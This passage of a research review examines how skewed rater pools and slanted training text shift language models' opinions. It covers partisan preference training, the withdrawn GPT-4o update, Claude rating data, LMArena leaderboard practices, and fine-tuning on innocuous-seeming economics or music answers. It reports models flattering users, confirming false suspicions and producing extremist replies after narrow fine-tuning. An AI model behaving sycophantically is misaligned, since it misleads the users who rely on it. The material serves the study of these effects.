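Part of the test used r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, dropped those that another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, flagged as revealing the writer's politics or other traits, and sampled 200 of the rest for each set of groups. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rated the replies from 1 to 5 on how strongly they affirmed the writer, how fully they accepted the writer's account, and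 how much they hedged.

Under DPO, the Democratic versions averaged 2.93 for affirming the author and the Republican versions averaged 2.66. When the judge scored a fixed set of 600 replies five times, the gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.34. Compared with the original models, the Republican versions affirmed authors less in all four cases, and the Democratic versions affirmed them more in three. The choice of target group made no clear difference to how much the models hedged or accepted the author's account.

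The Democratic versions affirmed people more but caved in less often when challenged. After each of 1,000 factual questions, the researchers told the model that its answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure. The Democratic versions changed a correct answer to a wrong one 10 percent of the time, and the Republican versions 13 percent. A single sycophancy score would have averaged these opposite tendencies together.

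"Sycophancy" may not be the right word for the Reddit result. In one post, a man left work for five hours while his grandmother was in the hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A version trained on Democrats' ratings replied that he wasn't the bad guy and that his employer might have staffing problems. The Republican version pointed to workplace policies. The most similar item in the training data was a question about whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the winning reply was "yes" for Democrats and "no" for Republicans. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may simply have learned different views about work and family. The similarity doesn't prove that this item caused the replies.

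As in the study of tone, the training method could matter more than the group. The average hedging score across all 13 groups was 1.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.3 after DPO. A likely reason is that the researchers had removed any training replies that hedged. Supervised fine-tuning copies the blunt style of the remaining replies, while DPO compares two equally blunt replies and learns mainly from how their opinions differ.

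The researchers trained each version only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance. They also had no control group of randomly chosen survey respondents, which they suggest adding in future work. This would show how much two versions differ when the people in each group share no particular trait.

### Does nationality leak through small talk?

In both experiments, the training data concerned the kind of judgment the researchers mainly wanted to change. A skewed pool would be more worrying if its opinions could also pass into a model through ratings of everyday conversations. A chatbot tuned on British users' ratings of small talk might then pick up British views on climate policy, and removing political prompts from the data wouldn't prevent that.

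Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford tested this in *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*. They took conversations from the PRISM dataset, left out those about values or controversial subjects, and collected about 600 pairs of answers for each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. In each pair, the rater had scored one answer at least two points above the other. They used DPO to train a copy of the same small model on each country's pairs, then gave all four copies multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys.

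None of the copies reliably matched its own country's opinions. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers, all four scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. The copy trained on British ratings matched Americans slightly better than the copy trained on American ratings. The American copy used slightly more colons and the British copy slightly more question marks. But a classifier trained to tell their writing apart was right only 53 percent of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

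The idea for the test came from an Anthropic experiment in which a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picked up the preference. The transfer failed when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained patterns specific to one model. Human ratings have no obvious counterpart to such patterns, so the experiment gives only a weak reason to expect a model to pick up raters' nationality from their ratings.

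The null result is weak evidence too. The model had only half a billion parameters, 600 pairs is little data, and the model's original training text may have fixed its opinions too firmly for small talk to change. The write-up calls the work "purely preliminary and exploratory", and an automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected it under a rule against AI-written posts. Still, Meng's identity would predict this result if Britons and Chileans mostly like the same answers to everyday questions.

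### From separate groups to a mixed crowd

Replacing one group's ratings entirely with another's changed toxicity by 0.035 and emotional awareness by 5 percentage points. Replacing Democrats' opinions with Republicans' changed the answers to divisive questions by about 27 points. Much of this contrast probably comes from how the winning answers differed from the losing ones. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked models' values across training stages, found that widely used preference datasets hardly changed those values, because the two answers in a pair usually express similar ones. When the researchers built pairs with a wider gap in values, the same kind of training changed the models substantially. Zhao and colleagues' pairs always argued for different answers, whereas many prompts in ordinary thumbs-up data will involve no political values.

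A platform also mixes ratings from different groups. If the effects grew in proportion to a group's share of the ratings, going from an even split to nine raters in ten would produce 40 percent of the full difference. That comes to about 0.014 on toxicity, 2 points on emotional awareness and 11 points on divisive questions. Proportional growth is a rough guess, since strong optimization can exaggerate a majority's influence, and a commercial chatbot is much larger than these models and goes through other training.

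No one in these experiments chose which answers to rate, either. Ali and colleagues assigned answers at random, defined the rating dimensions and removed about a quarter of their recruits because they were careless or rushed. A chatbot's users decide when to vote and what a thumbs-up means. If the angriest partisans vote most, the gap between the two groups' voters could be wider than the gap between the groups as a whole. None of the three experiments tested this, and none trained models on real people's votes between answers about policy.

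## Votes from chatbot users: ChatGPT's thumbs and public comparison sites

Commercial developers train chatbots on real people's votes, usually without knowing much about who cast them. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o on April 24 and 25. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

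OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory of its users, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

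The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they didn't explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that it had made a mistake. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model at run time) that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

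The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them. The test also couldn't show how people would feel about the flattery after a few weeks. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

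OpenAI knows what it put into the update, what its tests measured and why it released it, but it is less sure about the causes. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have played a part, and it says the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. To measure the contribution of the thumbs data, OpenAI would need to train a second version of the update that was identical except for omitting that data, and it mentions no such comparison in its account.

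Meta ran a similar comparison, changing only the weight on its model for predicting users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one, and that safety scores fell too. So a reward based on users' reactions can crowd out other rewards, as OpenAI suspects happened in its own case. The heart model was also bad at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

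A chatbot can become sycophantic this way even if its raters are perfectly representative. Suppose 60 percent of people in every group prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The correlation in Meng's identity is then zero, and any mix of groups gives the correct figure of 60 percent. Training can still exaggerate that majority, and at beta = 0.5 the chatbot would flatter people 69 percent of the time. The GPT-4o case therefore reflects a bias in what people prefer at least as much as a bias in who votes. The expert testers were surely less representative of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users than the people in the A/B test, but they came closer to spotting the problem. They were asked to compare the model's behavior with written rules, whereas users only had to say what they liked.

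Selection could have added to the effect if people who enjoy flattery click more often, but OpenAI didn't describe who clicked in its account. As one remedy, the company is considering an "alpha" phase in which users who want to give direct feedback can sign up to try a model before release. This might increase self-selection. OpenAI also says it will block a release over qualitative concerns about a model's behavior even when the A/B results look good, which deals with the preference bias more directly.

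### Who presses the buttons

The share of answers that people rate varies widely between products. Meta AI's rate of one heart per thousand messages is at the low end. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a programmers' assistant called Cider Chat, found thumbs on 0.6 percent of turns (about 200) and in 2 percent of conversations (about 120). Mozilla had a higher rate in 2023 with AI Explain, a tool that explained code examples on its reference site for web developers. During the 65 hours it was live, people voted on 3.34 percent of its 44,229 answers. That is about 1,480 votes, so at most about 6 percent of the tool's 24,132 users voted.

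There is little evidence on how people who click ChatGPT's thumbs buttons differ from people who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited respondents through their own social media accounts, AI forums and Prolific, where they screened for people who had given feedback. Seventy-six percent of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, but because of how they were recruited, this figure doesn't show how common that is among users in general. More than three-quarters of respondents were between 18 and 34, and 63 percent were men.

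In this sample, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association). The kinds of feedback people gave were similar across most demographic groups. The most common main reason for writing comments was to contribute to AI development, and the least common of the listed reasons was to raise a social or ethical concern. About a third of respondents who had given no feedback hadn't known they could.

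In a larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an automated classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In one common pattern, Claude confirmed a user's false suspicions. In another, it wrote messages to a romantic partner that the user seemed to send word for word.

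Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which people appeared to have already adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice or judgments in ways they seemed to regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to find harm that users notice, but users may give a thumbs-up to a harmful conversation if they don't notice the harm.

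The comparison doesn't prove that people preferred the risky answers, because nobody saw what Claude might have said instead. The higher ratings don't seem to be due to the subject of the conversations, since Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across all subjects. But people who rely heavily on Claude may rate it more generously whatever they discuss, which would be a selection effect. Sharma and colleagues also warn that rated conversations differ from Claude's ordinary traffic and may more often be problematic.

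The mix of ratings can also change over time. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but it may be because better models make fewer basic mistakes and so draw fewer complaints. Suppose 600 of 1,000 ratings are complaints about failed tasks and 40 come from risky conversations. If the complaints fall by half and nothing else changes, the risky share rises from 4 to 5.7 percent. A developer that retrains on the new ratings will give more weight to those conversations, even though nobody's behavior in them has changed.

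Other training data can limit such effects. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude generate 3,600 test conversations meant to invite risky replies, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them. Claude then answered each one up to 32 times, and the preference model chose the best answer. Choosing from more answers didn't change the share of risky replies much. Unlike users, who apparently liked these replies, the preference model didn't favor them, but it didn't reliably reject them either.

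Some developers also look for feedback in what people type. On a blog about its alignment research, OpenAI describes using AI models to find past conversations in which a user grew more upset, and to work out whether ChatGPT was at fault. This covers people who never click the feedback buttons, but leaves out anyone whose settings don't let OpenAI use their chats. Typed feedback is also selective. In Cider Chat, 0.2 percent of turns were extremely negative and only 0.03 percent extremely positive, so a developer relying on strong emotions would hear mostly from frustrated programmers.

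### LMArena

On public comparison sites, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best-known site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads the two answers, and picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so people can't vote for a favorite company unless they recognize its model's style. The site has reported tens of millions of these comparisons among more than 400 models.

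LMArena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula rather than by how often they win, because win rates would favor models that faced weak opponents. The formula gives each model one score, much as a reward model gives each answer one score. If model P beats model Q three times for every loss, and Q beats model R twice for every loss, the formula predicts that P would beat R six times for every loss, even if the two have never been compared. To set the scale, LMArena fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

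A model's score on a public comparison site such as LMArena describes how it did with the people who happened to vote and the prompts they wrote. In LMArena's (2025) analysis of its data from April to July 2025, slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages. LMArena classed about a third of the prompts as hard. It also released 140,000 conversations, with the outcome of each vote and labels for categories such as coding and creative writing. The main fields it lists for that dataset include no information about the voters, such as their age, country or profession.

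After a vote, people can continue the conversation with a new pair of models, and each new vote also counts toward the rankings. In the data, about 30 percent of votes came after the first in a session, and one session had 118 votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A few heavy voters may have changed the rankings, but the conversation history could also explain the change. The winning answer from one round becomes part of the conversation that both models see in the next, and the Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. LMArena didn't separate the effect of this history from any effect of who was voting.

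LMArena estimates how much the length and formatting of an answer sway voters, and can adjust for both. It can measure these from the text, but adjusting for voters' backgrounds in the same way would require information about the voters.

### Tuning models to the leaderboard

Developers can use LMArena to choose between versions of a model before releasing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the results they wanted.

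Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if voters are representative. If all 27 versions were equally good, random error alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above the true value. If the versions differed, the company would also be picking the one that suited LMArena's voters best. Releasing that version can pass the voters' tastes into a product without any training on their votes. Singh and colleagues note that the company may not release that version, because the model on the leaderboard may differ from the one customers can use.

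Companies can also train on the votes and prompts directly. LMArena says it shares 20 percent of its data with model providers to help them improve their models. Large companies receive more than others because their models appear in more contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent.

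When Singh and colleagues raised LMArena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's own prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The result doesn't show whether the model learned what the site's voters like or got better at the kinds of questions they ask. It also doesn't show whether any company has trained a released model this way, though LMArena tells voters that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained".

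Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing less often than its rivals. They disclose this. They also ran their own private tests to measure the advantage. They mainly object to unfairness between companies, and they recommend limiting private tests and publishing every score. Those changes would make the rankings a more accurate record of the votes but would not change who votes.

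### The French alternative

France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital affairs directorate run compar:IA, partly because little preference data exists in French. French made up 1.5 percent of an earlier public collection of a million conversations from Chatbot Arena's founders. On compar:IA, it accounts for 89 percent, and English for 9 percent. Since the site opened in October 2024, people have written over 600,000 prompts and compared answers from 104 models.

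This changes the language of the pool, but the voters are still volunteers. Termignon and colleagues say that outreach through schools and other institutions reinforces the volunteers' lean toward AI and digital tools. About 32 percent of prompts concern science, technology or education, which the researchers think may reflect heavy use in schools and universities. Politics and government account for 6 percent.

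The pool of voters may soon change a lot. Pix, a French platform that tests and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its course on AI, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site that way in 2026, about five times the number of people who had visited it by February. Students who come because of a course are less self-selected than people who come out of curiosity, but they are younger than the French population as a whole. Since the site doesn't record anyone's age, its operators would struggle to tell whether a change in its rankings came from a change in the models or from the arrival of the students.

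People also choose what to ask. They know that the site may publish their prompts, and Termignon and colleagues believe that this leads them to hold back confidential and work-related questions. The operators also remove the 5 percent of conversations that seem to contain personal information. Visitors may write short prompts to test the models rather than to get something done, and the site's publicity may encourage more questions about French culture than people would normally ask a chatbot. A model tuned on these votes would learn little about the private advice that makes up so much of the risky material in Claude's ratings.

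Termignon and colleagues also name biases that would affect any pool of voters. People may favor long, confident or emoji-filled answers, lose patience with a slow model, or vote without reading both answers. The setup also put models with downloadable weights at a disadvantage at first, because they ran without a system prompt while commercial models usually had one.

Unlike LMArena, compar:IA releases all of its data except conversations it removes for privacy, so outsiders can study these biases. In a survey of people who had requested the data, 8 of the 25 who replied had used them to train models. compar:IA's operators also publish a weekly ranking, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula like LMArena's, but describe it as indicative and mainly educational.

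### Filtering out careless voters

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to identify which users vote carefully. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks which they prefer, and some people may click at random. OpenAI can't easily check votes against known right answers, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li suggest taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better. Careful users should prefer the better model's answers more often than careless users do.

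They assume that the chance of a user choosing the better model's answer is

1/2 + attentiveness × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of the whole population that would prefer that answer. Attentiveness runs from 0 for a user who votes at random to 1 for one who always votes with care. If p is 80 percent, a user who picks the better model 80 percent of the time has an attentiveness of 1, and one who picks it 65 percent of the time has 0.5.

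A few votes aren't enough to estimate this number precisely. With 50 votes, the standard error for a fully attentive user in this example would be about 0.19. The method therefore combines each user's record with an estimate of how attentiveness varies across all users. The procedure, called expectation maximization, starts with a guess about that distribution, uses it to estimate each user's attentiveness, updates the distribution to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. The developer then drops the users who seem least attentive and trains on the remaining votes.

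Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. Careful votes came from a reward model, and careless ones were random. They removed the fifth of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness, then trained a model with DPO. In four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then had identical records. Because the users were simulated, the test doesn't show how well the formula describes real ones.

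Even a perfect filter of this kind would not make an unrepresentative pool of raters representative. In the example of the disputed tax, 75 percent of the raters' votes favored X, compared with 55 percent support in the country. If a fifth of the votes had been random, the measured figure would have been 70 percent. Removing those votes would bring it back to 75 percent, which reflects the raters' views more accurately but is further from the country's.

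The filter could also score raters as careless when they only disagree with the majority. The formula has one value of p for everyone, and in their tests Cai and Li assume that all users have the same average. Suppose one model always gives answer X to questions like the one about the tax, and the other always gives Y. Members of group A choose X 80 percent of the time and members of group B 30 percent. With p set at the raters' 75 percent, A's members would score as fully attentive, while B's members would get the lowest possible score because they choose X less than half the time. B's members would still get that score with p set at the country's true 55 percent, which is also above half. Dropping the lowest-scoring fifth would remove everyone in B, and support for X among the remaining raters would rise to 80 percent. At beta = 0.5, the chatbot would then give X 94 percent of the time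 instead of 90.

Real users vote on many subjects, and the two groups would agree on most of them, so B's members would rarely score this badly. Cai and Li also suggest grouping users when their prompts differ. A developer could group them by taste and compare B's members with one another. Researchers have proposed a similar approach for Community Notes, judging raters by how consistent they are with their own viewpoint. Grouping by taste would keep B's careful voters in the data, but nine in ten raters would still come from A.

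## Training models on the posts of one community

People who never rate a model's answers can also skew it by writing the text it learns from. To measure this, researchers have trained one copy of a model on text from the political left and another on text from the right, then compared the copies' answers. Early experiments used millions of real posts. More recent work has produced broad shifts with 200 or fewer answers, written for the purpose by a language model.

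### Tweets from Republicans and Democrats

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model trained on tweets by a party's supporters could predict how the party's supporters would answer a survey. From about a million active American Twitter users, they classified as Democrats those who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans those who followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. Democrats still outnumbered Republicans by about 2.5 to 1, so they randomly discarded some of the Democrats' tweets until each party had 4.76 million. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on each party's tweets.

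The copies generated 1,000 completions of phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" for each of 30 public figures and groups, and a separate program rated each completion as positive, neutral or negative. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" for the Democratic copy and "liar" for the Republican copy. In 97 percent of cases, the party whose copy generated more positive completions about a person or group also rated them higher in a national survey than the other party did.

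Training a model added little to what the tweets already showed. Averaging the tone of the real tweets that mentioned each name gave the right answer for 28 of the 30. In one check, about two-thirds of the generated tweets also appeared in the training data. Equalizing the number of tweets didn't make the people who wrote them typical of their parties. Both copies of the model rated the Democratic politician Andrew Yang highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter.

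Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, studied hostility between groups by training 12 models from three families on the same tweets. They had the models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". Before training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86 percent higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 83 percent higher for "they" than for "we". After training, those figures rose to 361 and 550 percent. If a fifth of a model's "we" sentences were negative both before and after training, the share of "they" sentences that were negative would rise from 31 to 62 percent.

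Hu and colleagues then removed some or all of the favorable "we" sentences and hostile "they" sentences from the tweets and trained GPT-2 again. Removing half of either kind made little difference, and removing all of one kind helped somewhat more. When they removed all of both kinds, the bias fell to the original model's level or lower. The filter may have worked so well because it selected sentences by their "we" and "they" words and their tone, which the test also measured. The result therefore doesn't show that the retrained models also lost the parties' opinions on other matters.

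### Text from Reddit and the news

Filtering hateful language out of training text can leave political opinions in place. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on six collections of text from left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral sources on Reddit and in the news. Before training, they removed text that a classifier marked as potentially hateful. They then measured the models' political leanings with the political compass test, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

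Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit forums moved unusually far, from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) on the social scale, but most of the other shifts were fairly small. Training for longer or on more text didn't push RoBERTa to either extreme. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics have accused the test of vague wording and a libertarian bias.

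The copies also differed slightly in practical tasks. When the researchers trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech, the one based on left-leaning Reddit forums scored 89.8 percent on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 percent for the one based on right-leaning forums. On hate speech against White people, the right-leaning copy scored higher, at 86.9 percent compared with 85.1 percent.

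The format of the text could be one reason many of these shifts were small. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used posts from Truth Social, a network with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. Training on unstructured posts was an inefficient way to shift a model's politics. The researchers then had a larger model write an instruction or question that each post could answer. Training on the resulting pairs clearly moved the models toward the intended side.

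Agiza and colleagues also used the larger model to discard posts that didn't express the desired ideology, so the training data was more partisan than the platforms. Even so, the contrast between formats matters for solicited examples, which are often questions and answers, because a given number of them may affect a chatbot more than the same number of ordinary posts. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, likewise found that fine-tuning on modest amounts of politically slanted text was enough to shift a model's results on political tests.

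### How opinions spread between topics

Training a model on slanted text about one subject can affect its answers about others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained two models on partisan answers about a single topic and found that the models' answers shifted in the same direction on most of the other topics tested.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four small models. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies on each of six topics, including crime, immigration and science, and compared the activity of the copies' neurons, the small computing units within a model. About 4 percent of the neurons differed strongly between the left-leaning and right-leaning copies on every topic.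 When the researchers transferred these neurons' activity from a right-leaning copy to the original model, its answers shifted to the right on all topics. A smaller set of neurons mainly affected answers on one topic.

Training on opinions about taxes could change a model's answers about crime partly because it adjusts neurons that both topics share. But keeping those neurons fixed during training reduced the spread to other topics by only about 20 percent on average, so most of the spread must happen some other way.

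### Two hundred answers about economics

The training data in those experiments was openly partisan. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether measured, factually defensible answers could have the same effect. They prepared 200 economics questions, each with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers in dry academic prose. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer emphasizes the economic cost of taxing capital and profits, the left-leaning answer emphasizes how much capital income and wealth belongs to the richest people, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency, fairness and ease of collection.

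The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. They then asked the copies about subjects that didn't appear in the training data. GPT-4.1 itself scored the replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers calculated

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

They call the range of topics with a statistically significant shift the breadth of the generalization. To see whether fine-tuning did more than draw out associations the original model already had, they also showed the original model five of the training examples and told it to keep the same style and perspective on all topics. This gives a second measure:

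amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from the five examples

The table shows some of the results. Negative numbers are shifts to the right, and the first column averages ten topics.

| What the model received | Ten topics | Criminal justice | Environment | Health | Cultural taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, right-leaning | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Fine-tuning, left-leaning | +0.19 | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
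| Fine-tuning, balanced | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Five examples, right-leaning | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Five examples, left-leaning | +0.15 | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| Right-leaning plus generic data | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Left-leaning plus generic data | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Graham and colleagues call this effect ideological generalisation. Both slanted copies moved significantly in the expected direction on all ten topics. The right-leaning copy moved further on criminal justice (−0.32) than on new economics questions (−0.23). The copies' answers also shifted on everyday subjects such as vacations and food, but hardly changed on subjects like jigsaw puzzles. The right-leaning copy even became more likely to choose "right" over "left" at a fork in the road, and "clockwise" over "counterclockwise". Some of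 the generalisation may therefore come from associations between words rather than from a coherent political outlook.

Style also affected the size of the shift. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone without changing the content, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13.

A judge with political leanings could distort these scores, so Graham and colleagues ran two checks without one. In 159 forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the left-leaning copy chose the left option 84 percent of the time, and the right-leaning copy chose it 23 percent of the time. They also used OpinionQA, the test built from Pew surveys, to compare how closely each copy matched Democrats and Republicans. The original model matched Democrats more closely than Republicans, by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap was 0.072 for the left-leaning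 copy and 0.008 for the right-leaning copy.

The effect was weaker in Gemma 3, a smaller Google model with downloadable weights, where the average shifts were −0.04 for the right-leaning answers and +0.09 for the left-leaning ones. The researchers apparently trained one copy per dataset, so their margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance differences between training runs.

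### Why the balanced answers moved the model right

The balanced copy of GPT-4.1 moved significantly to the right on all ten topics. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. The copy may also just have become more even-handed, since a model that starts on the left and moves toward the middle will register a shift to the right. On new economics questions, the original model scored 0.54, slightly left of the midpoint, and the balanced copy scored 0.50. On OpinionQA, the balanced copy matched both Democrats and Republicans better than the original did.

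The Gemma results support this reading. In the judge's scores, the balanced answers moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning answers did (−0.06 against −0.04), but left its average just above the midpoint. In the forced choices, which had no neutral option, the right-leaning copy was again clearly further right.

### Prompting and dilution

Graham and colleagues recommend showing a model a few training examples as a quick preview of what fine-tuning will do. This worked well for the left-leaning economics answers, where five examples produced about three-quarters of the eventual shift. It would have misled a developer working with the right-leaning answers. Those examples moved the model right on economics but barely moved it on other topics, and on three of the ten they moved it slightly left, so the developer would have missed nearly all of the spread beyond economics.

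The researchers also tested a common remedy, diluting narrow training data with ordinary material. They added 200 generic answers about subjects such as programming and productivity to each set of 200 economics answers. The left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift and still moved significantly on every topic. The right-leaning copy kept a significant shift on only two topics, the environment and science.

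The original model's political lean could explain why adding generic data weakened right-leaning training more than left-leaning training. Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots in late 2023 and early 2024, and most of the tests placed most of the chatbots left of center. Graham and colleagues suggest that right-leaning training has to overcome this lean, so it loses more of its effect when diluted. The experiment with Democrats' and Republicans' survey opinions similarly found smaller gains from Republican data. If this explanation holds, equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning material won't necessarily cancel out.

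### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to test for right-wing extremism, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 for left-wing extremism, such as support for revolutionary violence. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The researchers also asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each and counted the extreme replies.

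| Model | Right-wing test | Left-wing test | Extreme replies to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |

The rise from 0.09 to 0.28 for right-leaning economics isn't good evidence of a right-wing slant on its own, because the balanced copy scored the same. The right-leaning copy also scored slightly higher on the left-wing test than on the right-wing one. Many of the prompts push for an extreme reply, so fine-tuning on any of these sets may have made the model more willing to give one. In a later run with more replies per prompt, however, the right-leaning copy scored higher than the balanced one on the right-wing test (0.40 against 0.29, with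 the original at 0.14).

The open questions distinguish the copies more clearly because they don't invite extreme content. When asked about Asian people, the right-leaning economics copy described group differences in behavior as partly inherited, although the researchers had checked that its training answers kept to economics. The rate of extreme replies ranged from 70 percent for the question about Jewish people to zero for the questions about gay marriage and women in leadership. The average was 28 percent, but with only eight questions, the 95 percent interval runs from 7 to 48 percent.

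### Music and sports teams

The copy of the model trained on right-coded music answers scored highest on the right-wing test. It was trained on 100 conversational answers about songs and artists, written in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music. One answer recommends music for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy". The answers therefore contained clues about a type of person as well as a taste in music, and the model's politics accordingly moved right by an average of 0.22.

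Vaguer clues gave less predictable results. When Graham and colleagues trained a copy on answers in the voice of a classical music snob, its answers moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment and non-Western politics.

Terry's experiment with sports teams removed nearly all such clues. Each training example paired a question about the model's favorite team with a team name, and there were 98 examples for the coastal version and 99 for the Southern one. Terry then asked nine political questions, to be answered with a number from 0 to 9. On eight of them, the original model had put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single number. Both fine-tuned versions spread their answers more widely and became more supportive of the Second Amendment, which protects gun rights, but also of abortion. They sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original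 nearly always chose 9.

No one would expect this combination from the politics of the coasts or the South. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the model to express opinions, because the original usually denied having any. The training may also have made the model less coherent. When Terry asked for explanations, the Southern version sometimes replied that it had meant to answer 9 on gay marriage, and the coastal version explained a rating on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A third version trained on teams from across the country could have shown whether region mattered.

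For a developer, this is a different problem from ideological generalisation. Even if a set of examples has a known skew, training on it may cause political changes unrelated to that skew.

### What a fact-check would miss

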